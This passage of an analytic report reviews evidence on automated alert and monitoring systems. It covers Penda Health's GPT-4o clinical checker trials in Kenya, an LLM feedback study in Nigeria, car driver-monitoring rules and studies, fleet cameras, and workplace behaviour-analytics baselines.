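A third option is to let the model propose changes to the written rules and have people decide. Medical Xpress (2024) describes such a system at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Of its 1,727 suggestions, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and interviewed clinicians supported another 20. Together, these 96 changes would have removed 9.3% of nearly 3 million alerts. That is far less than the 54% for the US filter, but doctors can read each proposed change and object if they think it is dangerous, before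 any alert disappears.

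## Comparative trials of an AI checker in Kenyan clinics

To learn how an AI checker's alerts affect patients, researchers have to give the checker to some clinicians and withhold it from others, because logs of ignored alerts can't show how the same patients would have done without the alerts. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, has taken part in two such comparisons of a tool called AI Consult. In the first, doctors who read the clinicians' notes found fewer errors when the clinicians had the tool. In the second, a randomised trial, the notes were again better, but there was no clear benefit to patients.

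Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that one officer's team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

### How the tool works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which runs inside the software that officers use for their notes. When an officer fills in a field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, a large language model made by OpenAI. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for a moderate concern, appears as a bell that the officer can click or ignore. Red, for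 a possible danger to the patient, opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, but the officer doesn't have to change anything.

In one visit, an officer prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. A stool test had found no parasites, so the tool showed a red alert and recommended stopping the drug, and the officer removed it. NPR reports another visit, in which an officer thought a baby boy with a fever and a stuffy nose just had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert recommending that she check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. That officer finds about half of the recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong.

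### Where its norm comes from

AI Consult's norm is partly learned and partly written. GPT-4o learned roughly what good care looks like from human text, and Penda's prompt adds a summary of clinical guidelines, details of the clinics' own protocols, and examples of notes that deserve each colour. Nobody trained the model on Penda's records, so its norm doesn't simply describe what Penda's officers usually do, whereas the Pittsburgh models described usual practice at their hospital.

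Usual practice still affected the tool's thresholds, which are instructions and examples in the prompt rather than numbers. Penda wrote examples to make sure missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, would trigger a red. Early versions also returned red for many gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues didn't think these alerts were unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too big a change in how officers took notes, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. It also stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics can't do.

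Dropping recommendations for unavailable tests only removed useless advice. Loosening the threshold for flagging gaps in the patient history is more debatable, because a gap that is common at Penda may now pass without a red alert even if it matters to the patient. The change was probably a sensible way to avoid alert fatigue. But if a clinic loosened the threshold every time its staff fell short of the guidelines, the checker would end up enforcing local habits.

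The learned part of the norm also clashed with local practice. In a survey, officers asked Penda to bring the tool closer to Kenyan guidelines, and one mentioned problems with meningitis and heart attacks. Another complained of getting a red for prescribing injections even after writing in the notes that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The model apparently gave this explanation too little weight, whereas the Pittsburgh software wrongly flagged the missing heparin because it couldn't process the notes that explained it.

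### The 2025 study of clinicians' notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study by Korom and colleagues covers 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. The tool ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have received.

At first, showing officers the alerts made little difference. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one red unresolved. Penda made the tool faster and more reliable, and in March began a campaign to get officers to use it. Colleagues coached the officers, and managers told each one how often they left a red unresolved and how that compared with everyone else. The share of visits with an unresolved red fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. Because the main results start in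 March, they measure the combined effect of the alerts and the campaign.

A panel of 108 physicians, selected by OpenAI, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. From March on, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. In the first month, they made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

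These percentages are relative. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents one treatment error for every 14 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from about 57% to about 49%. So the physicians still found a treatment error in roughly half the visits where the clinician had the tool.

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their kappa (agreement beyond chance) was between 0.22 and 0.29, near the bottom of the range for the Pittsburgh reviewers. This weakness probably doesn't explain the result, since random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups rather than create one.

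The ratings can also be used to check the alerts. When the last treatment alert of a visit was red, the physicians found a treatment error 68% of the time, compared with 54% for yellow and 34% for green. A red alert was therefore informative, but a green one was weak evidence that the treatment was correct. The colours did not predict errors in the choice of tests, where the rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

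### Learning medicine or learning to write notes

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first alert of any kind was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them.

This would be a valuable effect, but the clinicians may also have been learning to write notes that avoid alerts. AI Consult has access only to the notes, so an officer who always took the patient's temperature but seldom recorded it could avoid red alerts by recording it, without any change in the patient's care. The notes did get longer, and by the end a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. First alerts about treatment were also red less often over time, which is harder to explain by fuller histories.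 But a treatment plan can look incomplete just because nobody wrote down the advice given to the patient.

The researchers also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors and 47% fewer history errors in the group with the tool, while the physicians found 13% and 32% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming for it. Clinicians who had spent weeks satisfying one OpenAI model might well have been writing notes that suited another. The same notes could also mislead a later model trained on them. The physicians' ratings are less open to this problem, but the physicians also saw only the notes.

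Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached about 39% of them. In the group with the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. What patients do afterwards can be a misleading measure. Patients who had received medicine that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate medicine (12.3%). Some people presumably want an antibiotic they don't need, and may go to another clinic if a checker stops the prescription.

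OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff were among the authors.

### The randomised trial

The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group they were in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know the patients' groups, decided which cases counted as failures.

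Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) ranged from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

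It may seem odd that the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool while the adjusted odds were lower. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Officers with the tool saw 73% of the trial's patients at one clinic and only 13% at another. Suppose clinic A has sicker patients than clinic B, and the tool helps at both:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
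| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 200 (1%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both | 32 of 1,200 (2.7%) | 23 of 1,200 (1.9%) |

The overall rate is higher with the tool only because most of its patients were at clinic A. Something similar probably happened in the trial, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate. But NPR's "23% decrease in treatment failures" depends on a statistical model, since the actual count of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

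The same physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for the diagnosis, for the treatment plan and for completeness. The trial's more specific measures of care moved much less:

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients prescribed antibiotics | 79% | 76% |
| Feverish patients treated correctly, including by withholding antibiotics | 46% | 42% |
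| Antimalarials prescribed without a positive test | 24% | 20% |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Young children assessed and diagnosed with malnutrition | 36% | 38% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Most of the groups were small, with only 59 patients receiving antimalarials, so the trial could have missed real effects. But the blood-pressure figures come from more than 5,500 adults, and if better notes reflected much better diagnosis, we might expect some sign of it there. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost four cents, though the researchers decided to look at costs only after the trial.

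### How officers handled the red alerts

The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. Doctors override most conventional alerts, so the share of alerts that officers followed at least partly is high by comparison.

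Advice can be safe and appropriate even when the officer made no real mistake, so the 92% doesn't measure the tool's precision. Pharmacists in the Korean anticoagulant study likewise judged many more alerts to be relevant than to need action. However, the physicians thought the officers should have responded differently in 72% of the cases. To reach that figure, they must have faulted at least half of the officers who partly followed the advice. Either officers were ignoring a lot of useful advice, or the physicians, working from the record, underestimated the officers' reasons.

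Officers may also be poor at rejecting bad advice. In an earlier version of AI Consult, they had to request the model's feedback. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when that version was in use. They found actively harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%), and in 67 of these it appeared in the officer's final notes, even though officers had changed nothing in 62% of all the records. Penda's staff had audited 100 visits with the same version and found no unsafe advice, although at a rate of 7.8% we would expect about eight cases. The staff probably used a more lenient standard.

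### Why better notes may not mean better outcomes

The two studies are compatible, because treatment failure is so rare that even a real reduction in errors would prevent few failures. Suppose every treatment failure at Penda results from a treatment error, and the tool prevents 13% of those errors, as in the first study. Failures would then fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to between 17 and 18. The trial's sample was large enough to detect a fall from 20 to 10, but by the same kind of calculation, detecting the smaller change would take well over 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

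The assumption that every failure comes from an error is also generous to the tool. Many infections seen at a clinic clear up whatever the officer prescribes. But the tool might be best at preventing the most dangerous errors, which would make the benefit larger. Some benefits, such as those of treating high blood pressure, would also take much longer than 14 days to appear.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's standards were already high, which left less room for improvement. Some officers in the control group had also probably used the tool for weeks, because the first study had just ended at the same company. If they learned anything lasting from it, the control group would have improved too, and the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

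The researchers conclude that a large benefit is unlikely and a modest one possible. They found no sign that the tool caused harm, but note that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. They also see strong evidence that the tool improved both documentation and care. The University of Birmingham's press release is headlined *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The evidence for better notes is strong, but the evidence for better decisions is weaker because it comes mostly from people reading those notes. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, though OpenAI had no role in the trial.

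A study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), tested whether reading the notes is a good way to judge care. At two clinics in Kano, 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote care plans, then revised the plans after feedback from a language model. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, then rated both versions of each plan without being told which was which.

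The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians who had met the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that share by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. The feedback slightly reduced the number of plans with missing medicines. It also led the health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, only one of which came back positive.

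For 59 patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the written records. In their ratings, the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision, but in the ratings of the physicians who had examined those patients, it was only about four points lower, a difference that could again be due to chance. If the Kenyan ratings overstate the improvement to a similar degree, much of the improvement in the notes could have made no difference to patients.

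The on-site physicians may have been wrong. The disagreement was mostly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics, who had more training, may have been better at judging the long-term risk. The researchers also picked the 59 cases because the first ratings were unusual, so the gap might be smaller among ordinary patients. And because the health workers' plans never affected treatment, the study couldn't measure whether anyone got better.

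Abaluck and colleagues also found that the health workers were poor at sorting good advice from bad. Of the changes the model recommended, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the changes the health workers made, so they did only slightly better than if they had followed the advice at random.

No later trial of a similar checker seems to have shown that patients benefit. *Primary Care AI Fails to Improve Patient Outcomes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of ten studies of AI support in primary care published up to 2025. Only two were trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither found a benefit. Most of the tools in the review detected diseases rather than checking clinicians' decisions, so they are only loosely comparable to AI Consult.

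A newer model than GPT-4o might give better advice, as Agweyu and colleagues expect, but that alone might not change much. The physicians in their trial already approved of 92% of the red alerts, and officers fully followed only about a fifth of them.

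## Observation and surveys of monitored drivers

The Kenyan officers had time to read a red alert and decide how to respond. A warning in a car has to get a distracted driver's attention within seconds, so it is usually a beep and a short message. Researchers have filmed a few drivers responding to such warnings and asked thousands of others what they think of them. There is much less evidence on whether the warnings prevent crashes.

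### How a car detects inattention

Subaru's DriverFocus is a fairly typical camera system. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, describe an infrared camera above the central screen that tracks the driver's eyes and head position to detect distraction, and blinking and eye closure to detect drowsiness. When it detects distraction, the car beeps three times and displays a message to keep eyes on the road. Distraction warnings are off while the turn signal is on or the car is reversing, because drivers then have good reasons to look elsewhere.

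In systems like this, software estimates from the video where the driver is looking, and the car gives a warning when the time spent looking away from the road reaches a limit. Developers typically train the software to recognise gaze direction or drowsiness from labelled images of people, but the limit is a written rule that an engineer or a regulator chooses. Dress-code software works the same way when it detects a short skirt and then applies the school's rule. Because the camera can only record behaviour, a driver who looks at the road while thinking about work gets no warning.

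Mazda's Driver Attention Alert learns a norm from the driver's own steering, without a camera pointed at the driver. According to Mazda's service manual *Driver Attention Alert System*, the car measures the steering angle and its own turning motion during about 20 minutes of driving at 65 km/h or more. From these it sets a threshold for how much the car normally sways. It then keeps averaging later measurements and prompts the driver to take a break if the sway exceeds the threshold. The car deletes this baseline when the driver switches off the ignition, stops for 15 minutes, or spends half an hour below 65 km/h.

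A personal baseline has the same weakness here as it does for an employee who has always downloaded 500 files a day. A driver who is exhausted from the start may sway a lot during the first 20 minutes, and the car would treat the swaying as normal. According to the manual, the car also recommends a break if it has given no warning for two hours after setting the baseline, however steadily the person is driving. Another version, described in Mazda's *How to Use the Driver Attention Alert (DAA)*, gives no warning during the first hour of a drive and keeps the behavioural data inside the car.

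### The European limits

Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the European Union have had to include a distraction warning system (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). The requirement had applied to newly approved vehicle types since July 2024, under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023).

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) require the car to warn a driver who has been looking down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or for 6 seconds at speeds from 20 km/h up to 50 km/h. "Down" means roughly more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, which usually includes the lap, the gear lever and the lower dashboard, but not the windscreen, the windows or a 10-degree margin around them. Manufacturers can add up to 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that they have declared in advance.

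A fixed limit like this produces odd results. At 49 km/h, a driver can travel 82 metres while looking down before the car has to respond, but at 50 km/h the distance is 49 metres. At 130 km/h it is 126 metres.

The Commission said it aimed to set requirements that manufacturers could realistically meet, given how immature the technology was and how much drivers differ. The limits are therefore not an estimate of how long a driver can safely look down. The 3.5-second limit is lenient by the standard of research that Cox and colleagues cite, which suggests that even a useful look away from the road ahead, such as checking for traffic from the side, protects against crashes only if the driver looks back within two seconds.

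The rule also covers only single long looks. A driver who reads a phone for three seconds, looks up for one, and reads for another three may never trigger the compulsory warning. Manufacturers decide how long a glance up must last to reset the timer, but the minimum they set must be at least 50 milliseconds. The European Commission plans to adopt requirements on intermittent distraction by July 2027.

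To approve a car, testers have a driver stare at a series of points, such as each knee, the glove box and the infotainment screen, in two speed ranges. The system fails if it misses the same point in the first test and in two retests. This spot check measures recall and doesn't count warnings given to attentive drivers, so a car that gave too many could still pass. The rule requires manufacturers to minimise false warnings but sets no maximum rate. By default, the test driver has no glasses, hat or beard, but manufacturers must separately provide evidence that the system works for a representative range of drivers.

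Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. The rule also forbids the system from identifying the driver, which may be why data-protection advocates were satisfied with the new requirement, as n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) reported. But car testers found the beeping annoying. Similar warnings may spread beyond Europe, since in March 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a regulation based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

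### How drivers adapted to Autopilot's reminders

Drivers who get the same warning every day can learn when to expect it. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 people as they got used to Tesla's Autopilot, which steers within the lane and controls the speed but requires the driver to supervise. None had used such a system before, and each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month while cameras filmed the driver and the road. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, had annotators label the drivers' hands, gaze and activities frame by frame around each Autopilot warning.

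At the time, Autopilot checked drivers' attention with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel, not with a camera. The standard it applied, that drivers keep their hands on the wheel, was entirely a written rule. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the central screen showed a grey icon, a text message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, the icon turned red and the car began to beep. In the last stage, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

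The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, 98% of which ended at the silent first stage. Their behaviour changed over the month:

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
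| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Over time, the drivers ended the reminders a little sooner and let fewer escalate. Mueller and colleagues describe this as learning to respond faster, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just as long to put one back in the last week as in the first. Drivers could stop a reminder in other ways, such as turning a dial on the steering wheel or nudging the wheel with a knee.

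When drivers took both hands off the wheel again after a reminder, they also did so about 1.1 seconds sooner in week 4 than in week 1. In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the shares spent looking off the road and on things like phones and food each rose by nine points. The researchers conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the car responded more severely, which is different from learning when it was safe to do so.

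Precision can be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. If a real problem means having both hands off the wheel, the reminders' precision rose from about 20% in the first week to 57% in the fourth, largely because the drivers broke the rule more often. A manufacturer that reported only precision would appear to have improved its product.

The reminder could also distract drivers. They looked at the road 77% of the time in the 10 seconds before a first-stage reminder but only 56% of the time during it, because they were looking at the screen where it appeared. They soon went back to watching the road. The EU rule requires a sound or vibration as well as a visual warning, so drivers there shouldn't have to notice an icon to know that something is wrong.

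Sixteen reminders ended in a lockout, nine of them in the first week and only one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues take this decline as evidence that a penalty deters serious misuse. They may well be right, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The annotators could see the driver's hands in nine of the lockouts. In eight of those, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the first reminder began, so some of these drivers may have thought they were complying.

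No comparison group drove without the reminders, so the study can't separate learning about the reminders from growing comfort with the car. A companion study (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 2024) suggests that comfort contributes. It followed 29 people who drove a Volvo with a similar system, in three groups that differed in software version or recruitment. All three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the automation than without it, and two became more distracted in the second half of the month.

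Neither study can show how crash risk changed. If drivers crash once every 500,000 miles, we would expect about 0.02 crashes in the Tesla study's 12,161 miles. The change in behaviour doesn't show it either, because long lapses of attention became rarer while short ones became more common. Longer lapses are more dangerous, but IIHS points out that short ones can become so frequent that the attention between them does little good. A camera would stop drivers from using a knee to pass the system's check, but they could still learn to look up just before the timer runs out.

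### What owners and truck drivers say

Most of the Subaru owners surveyed by Cox and colleagues liked being monitored. In September 2024, 3,475 US owners of cars with the DriverFocus monitoring system completed the survey. Of these, 70% wanted the system in their next car, and 64% of those who used it agreed that it encouraged them to drive better or more safely. Only 4% of owners with a driver profile had switched the monitoring off in their settings, most often because of the number of alerts (41%) or annoyance (40%).

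The switch-off rate partly reflects how DriverFocus is designed. The system usually turns itself back on every time the car starts, and it stays off only if the driver has registered a profile, changed the setting there, and been recognised by the camera. Many drivers who dislike the alerts probably put up with them rather than switch the system off. In the whole sample, 44% found the alerts annoying and 28% found them distracting.

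The sample is also unusual. Subaru emailed 200,000 owners, and 1.7% completed the survey, which IIHS designed with the company. More than two-thirds of respondents were over 60. Older drivers are distracted less often, so they probably get fewer alerts and have less reason to complain.

The owners' complaints about false alerts are more informative than their overall approval. Of those who had received distraction alerts, 43% said they hadn't been distracted when most or all of the alerts came. When asked what they had been doing at those times, 52% mentioned changing lanes, 37% the navigation, radio or climate controls, and 24% looking at the instruments.

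Cox and colleagues regard most of these as correct alerts. Adjusting the radio takes a driver's eyes off the road, and an alert during a lane change suggests that the driver didn't signal. The researchers seem to be asking whether the system correctly detected what the driver did, such as looking away, while the drivers are asking whether it was acceptable. In the experiment on dress codes and meal policies, people likewise saw fewer violations when they judged whether a rule was broken than when they reported the facts. Drivers are also judging themselves, which gives them another reason to be lenient.

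Some alerts were plainly wrong, though. Among 595 owners who said they had received alerts when they were not distracted and were rarely or never looking away, 31% had been shifting in their seat and 13% had been touching their face or head. Drowsiness alerts seem even less reliable. Of the 1,163 owners who had received one, 81% had received at least one when they didn't feel drowsy, and 12% had received one when they were about to fall asleep. These figures don't show what share of alerts were correct, because the survey counted people rather than alerts, and drivers may not notice how tired they are.

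Nearly one in five users (19%) believed that an alert had helped them avoid a crash. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows what would have happened without the alert. Only 2% reported a crash that an alert might have helped them avoid, so if the users are right, the alerts prevented about nine out of ten such crashes. That seems implausibly high, and many of the 19% were probably remembering moments that would have ended harmlessly anyway.

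The European Transport Safety Council's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports on a German Road Safety Council survey of more than 500 truck drivers. Frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracted or annoyed 53% of them, and nearly one in five often switched their systems off. The survey covered driver assistance in general, including automatic braking and cruise control, so the results don't show how drivers react specifically to cameras or to systems that learn.

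Of the truck drivers, 56% turned off lane-keeping assistance, more than any other system, while only 5% turned off emergency braking. Most considered the systems useful. About a third had received no instruction in how to use them, and ETSC blames poor training more than indifference to safety. Confusing warnings could also be responsible, and ETSC's president said that manufacturers should reduce false alarms. As in hospitals, alert fatigue would make it hard to tell from the switch-off rates which warnings deserved to be turned off.

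A warning system can prevent crashes only if drivers leave it on. Surveys like these show whether they will, but not how many crashes the system prevents.

### Insurance claims

Insurance records include crashes that lead to a claim. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, used them to assess Mazda's safety features, including the Driver Attention Alert. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) covers about 11 million insured vehicle-years (one vehicle-year is one vehicle insured for one year). The analysis adjusted for the car's model and year, the state, the driver's age and other differences.

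Mazda sells its features in bundles, so HLDI compared cars that had a given bundle with cars that had none. One bundle included automatic braking that detects pedestrians, help with staying in lane, and several other features. Cars with this bundle had 30% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, while cars with all of those features plus the Driver Attention Alert had only 23% fewer. The two groups had 16% and 13% fewer claims, respectively, for damage to the policyholder's own car.

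The gap between the bundles could easily come from remaining differences between the cars or their owners, so it doesn't mean that the alert causes crashes. The alert became available only in the 2021 model year, and cars with that exact bundle made up 5% of the data. Few of the newer Mazdas had no safety features, so the comparison group was small.

The alert may also have had too few chances to help. HLDI notes that it becomes active only after about 20 minutes at 41 to 86 mph and may not work where lane markings are unclear. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) suggests that it may activate too rarely to affect claim rates, since many claims come from low-speed accidents in car parks. If 3% of claims involved tired drivers on fast roads and the alert prevented a fifth of those, total claims would fall by 0.6%, which would be almost impossible to detect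 given a seven-point gap between bundles.

Unlike the Tesla study, claims data cover an enormous amount of driving but don't record whether the alert sounded, whether the driver took a break, or what kind of crash occurred. If the data show no benefit, researchers can't tell whether drivers ignored the alert or never received it. Mazda's alert relies on steering, so the result is only loosely relevant to cameras that track the eyes.

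### Cameras in commercial fleets

In commercial fleets, software in the cab recognises behaviour such as phone use, and a manager may later review the video with the driver. The software learns to recognise such behaviour, but the vendor or employer usually decides what counts as a violation.

Vendors try to keep false alerts away from managers. Motive sends events that its software classifies with high confidence straight to the manager's dashboard, while staff review the less certain ones first, according to Transport Topics' *Fleets Deploy AI to Enable In-Cab Driver Coaching*. This should make the alerts managers see more accurate, but it won't catch high-confidence errors. If the software classifies a hand on the cheek as a phone call with 99% confidence, nobody at Motive checks the alert before the manager sees it.

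Such a mistake can affect someone's job. Transport Topics' *How AI Is Unlocking New Value From Onboard Cameras* describes a company that uses information from its cameras in performance reviews, partly to reward safe drivers. The cameras also identify drivers by facial recognition, which the EU rule forbids for the compulsory warning system.

A before-and-after study of fleet monitoring by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tracked 354 drivers in seven fleets over 3.8 million miles, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The rate of severe safety events fell 64% in one fleet and 37% in another while the drivers had on-board monitoring and coaching. The researchers removed the systems after nine months, and the decrease persisted over the two more months they followed the drivers.

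If the drivers had only been reacting to the equipment, we might expect severe safety events to return once it was gone. Coaching or new habits probably explain some of the improvement. But two months is a short time, and a general trend towards safer driving would produce the same pattern. The study also measured severe safety events rather than crashes alone, so the percentages can't be read as reductions in crashes.

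*Report validates safety benefits of AI-enabled dash cams*, from the camera vendor Samsara, gives a much larger figure. It reports a 73% reduction in crashes over 30 months for customers using cameras that face both the road and the driver, along with alerts and coaching. Detected phone use fell by 96% in the larger fleets. Companies that choose to buy cameras may also be hiring more carefully or replacing old trucks. Some may have bought the cameras after an unusually bad year. If a fleet normally has 12 crashes a year and installs cameras after a year with 20, a return to normal will look like a 40% reduction.

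Samsara's own results suggest that something besides the cameras may have changed. Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras* explains that the analysis also compared customers' public safety scores from before and after they installed the system. The scores improved by 43% for unsafe driving and by 83% for drugs and alcohol. It is not obvious how a camera that detects phone use and drowsiness would reduce drug violations more than dangerous driving. Drug violations may be rare enough for the percentage to vary widely, but the fleets may also have been becoming stricter about safety in general.

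How managers use the cameras probably matters a lot. Walton College's *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?* summarises interviews with 25 managers and some follow-up with drivers. The researchers found that the technology helped when it supported coaching, but poorly integrated systems could lead drivers to avoid them, rely on them too much or become less vigilant. Interviews can uncover such reactions but can't measure how common they are or whether they cause crashes.

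The simplest way to measure how cameras affect crashes would be to install them in a randomly chosen half of a large fleet's trucks and compare the two halves over the same months. In June 2026, the American Transportation Research Institute was still recruiting companies for a study of whether driver-facing cameras reduce crashes, according to Carrier Atlas' *ATRI Launches Driver-Facing Camera Study, Seeks Fleet Participants*. The institute plans to compare each fleet before and after installation. Unless it also follows similar fleets without cameras, a fall in crashes will be as hard to interpret as Samsara's.

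## Field studies of electronic monitoring at work

Fleet cameras flag behaviour that a vendor or employer has listed in advance, such as holding a phone. Office misconduct is harder to list, since an employee who copies 300 files might be stealing them or backing them up. Some employers therefore buy behaviour-analytics software, which learns how each employee usually uses a computer and flags departures from that pattern. Independent evidence on these alerts is scarce. Researchers have studied electronic monitoring in general much more, but most of that work predates software that learns norms. The equipment in those studies typically counted things like calls or keystrokes, and the employer set the standard for good work.

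### How the software learns a baseline

The software starts with logs that show who did what, when and on which device. It turns them into daily counts for each employee, such as logins at night, files opened and messages sent outside the company. Over several weeks it works out the average of each count and its standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies. A simple version then scores each new day:

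score = (today's count − average count) / standard deviation

When a system scores people by how many standard deviations they are from their own average, people with steady habits are the easiest to flag. Suppose Ana opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10. If she opens 90 today, her score is 5, and a threshold of 3 would flag her. Ben also averages 40, but his work is more irregular and his standard deviation is 30, so the same 90 files give him a score of 1.7 and no alert.

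The software learns the averages and standard deviations, but people choose what to count and where to set the threshold. They often add written rules, such as extra points for an employee who has resigned. Many products, including Microsoft's, also compare employees with their peers.

The software keeps updating the baseline so that someone who changes jobs doesn't trigger alerts forever. A patient thief can take advantage of this. If Ana opened 5% more files each week, she would be opening about 106 a day after 20 weeks, but her typical day would never look very unusual compared with the month before. But someone who suddenly covers for a sick colleague would trigger an alert at once.

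Even a strict threshold can produce many false alerts. If daily counts of employees' activity followed a bell curve, chance alone would push a given count more than 3 standard deviations above its average about one day in 740. A company that tracks 20 counts for each of 1,000 employees checks 20,000 counts a day, so it would get about 27 alerts a day, or 6,750 in a working year of 250 days. If five employees steal data that year and the software flags each of them once, about one alert in 1,350 would be for a real theft. Vendors can reduce the number of alerts by requiring several unusual counts at once, but real activity has more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, which increases it.

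The products' performance in practice is hard to check because employers rarely release their logs or reveal how many investigations found no wrongdoing. Researchers often use artificial logs instead, such as a well-known set from Carnegie Mellon University that includes fictional data thieves. Artificial employees have fewer unusual but innocent reasons to change their routines than real people do, so a low rate of false alerts on these logs is weak evidence that the rate would be low in a real office.

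Simple counts can mislead managers even when no system has learned a norm to compare them with. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist whose employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments. Managers told her to spend less time with patients, but the tracked times didn't show that she was adjusting medicines for people with chronic diseases and often needed an interpreter.

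### Performance and stress

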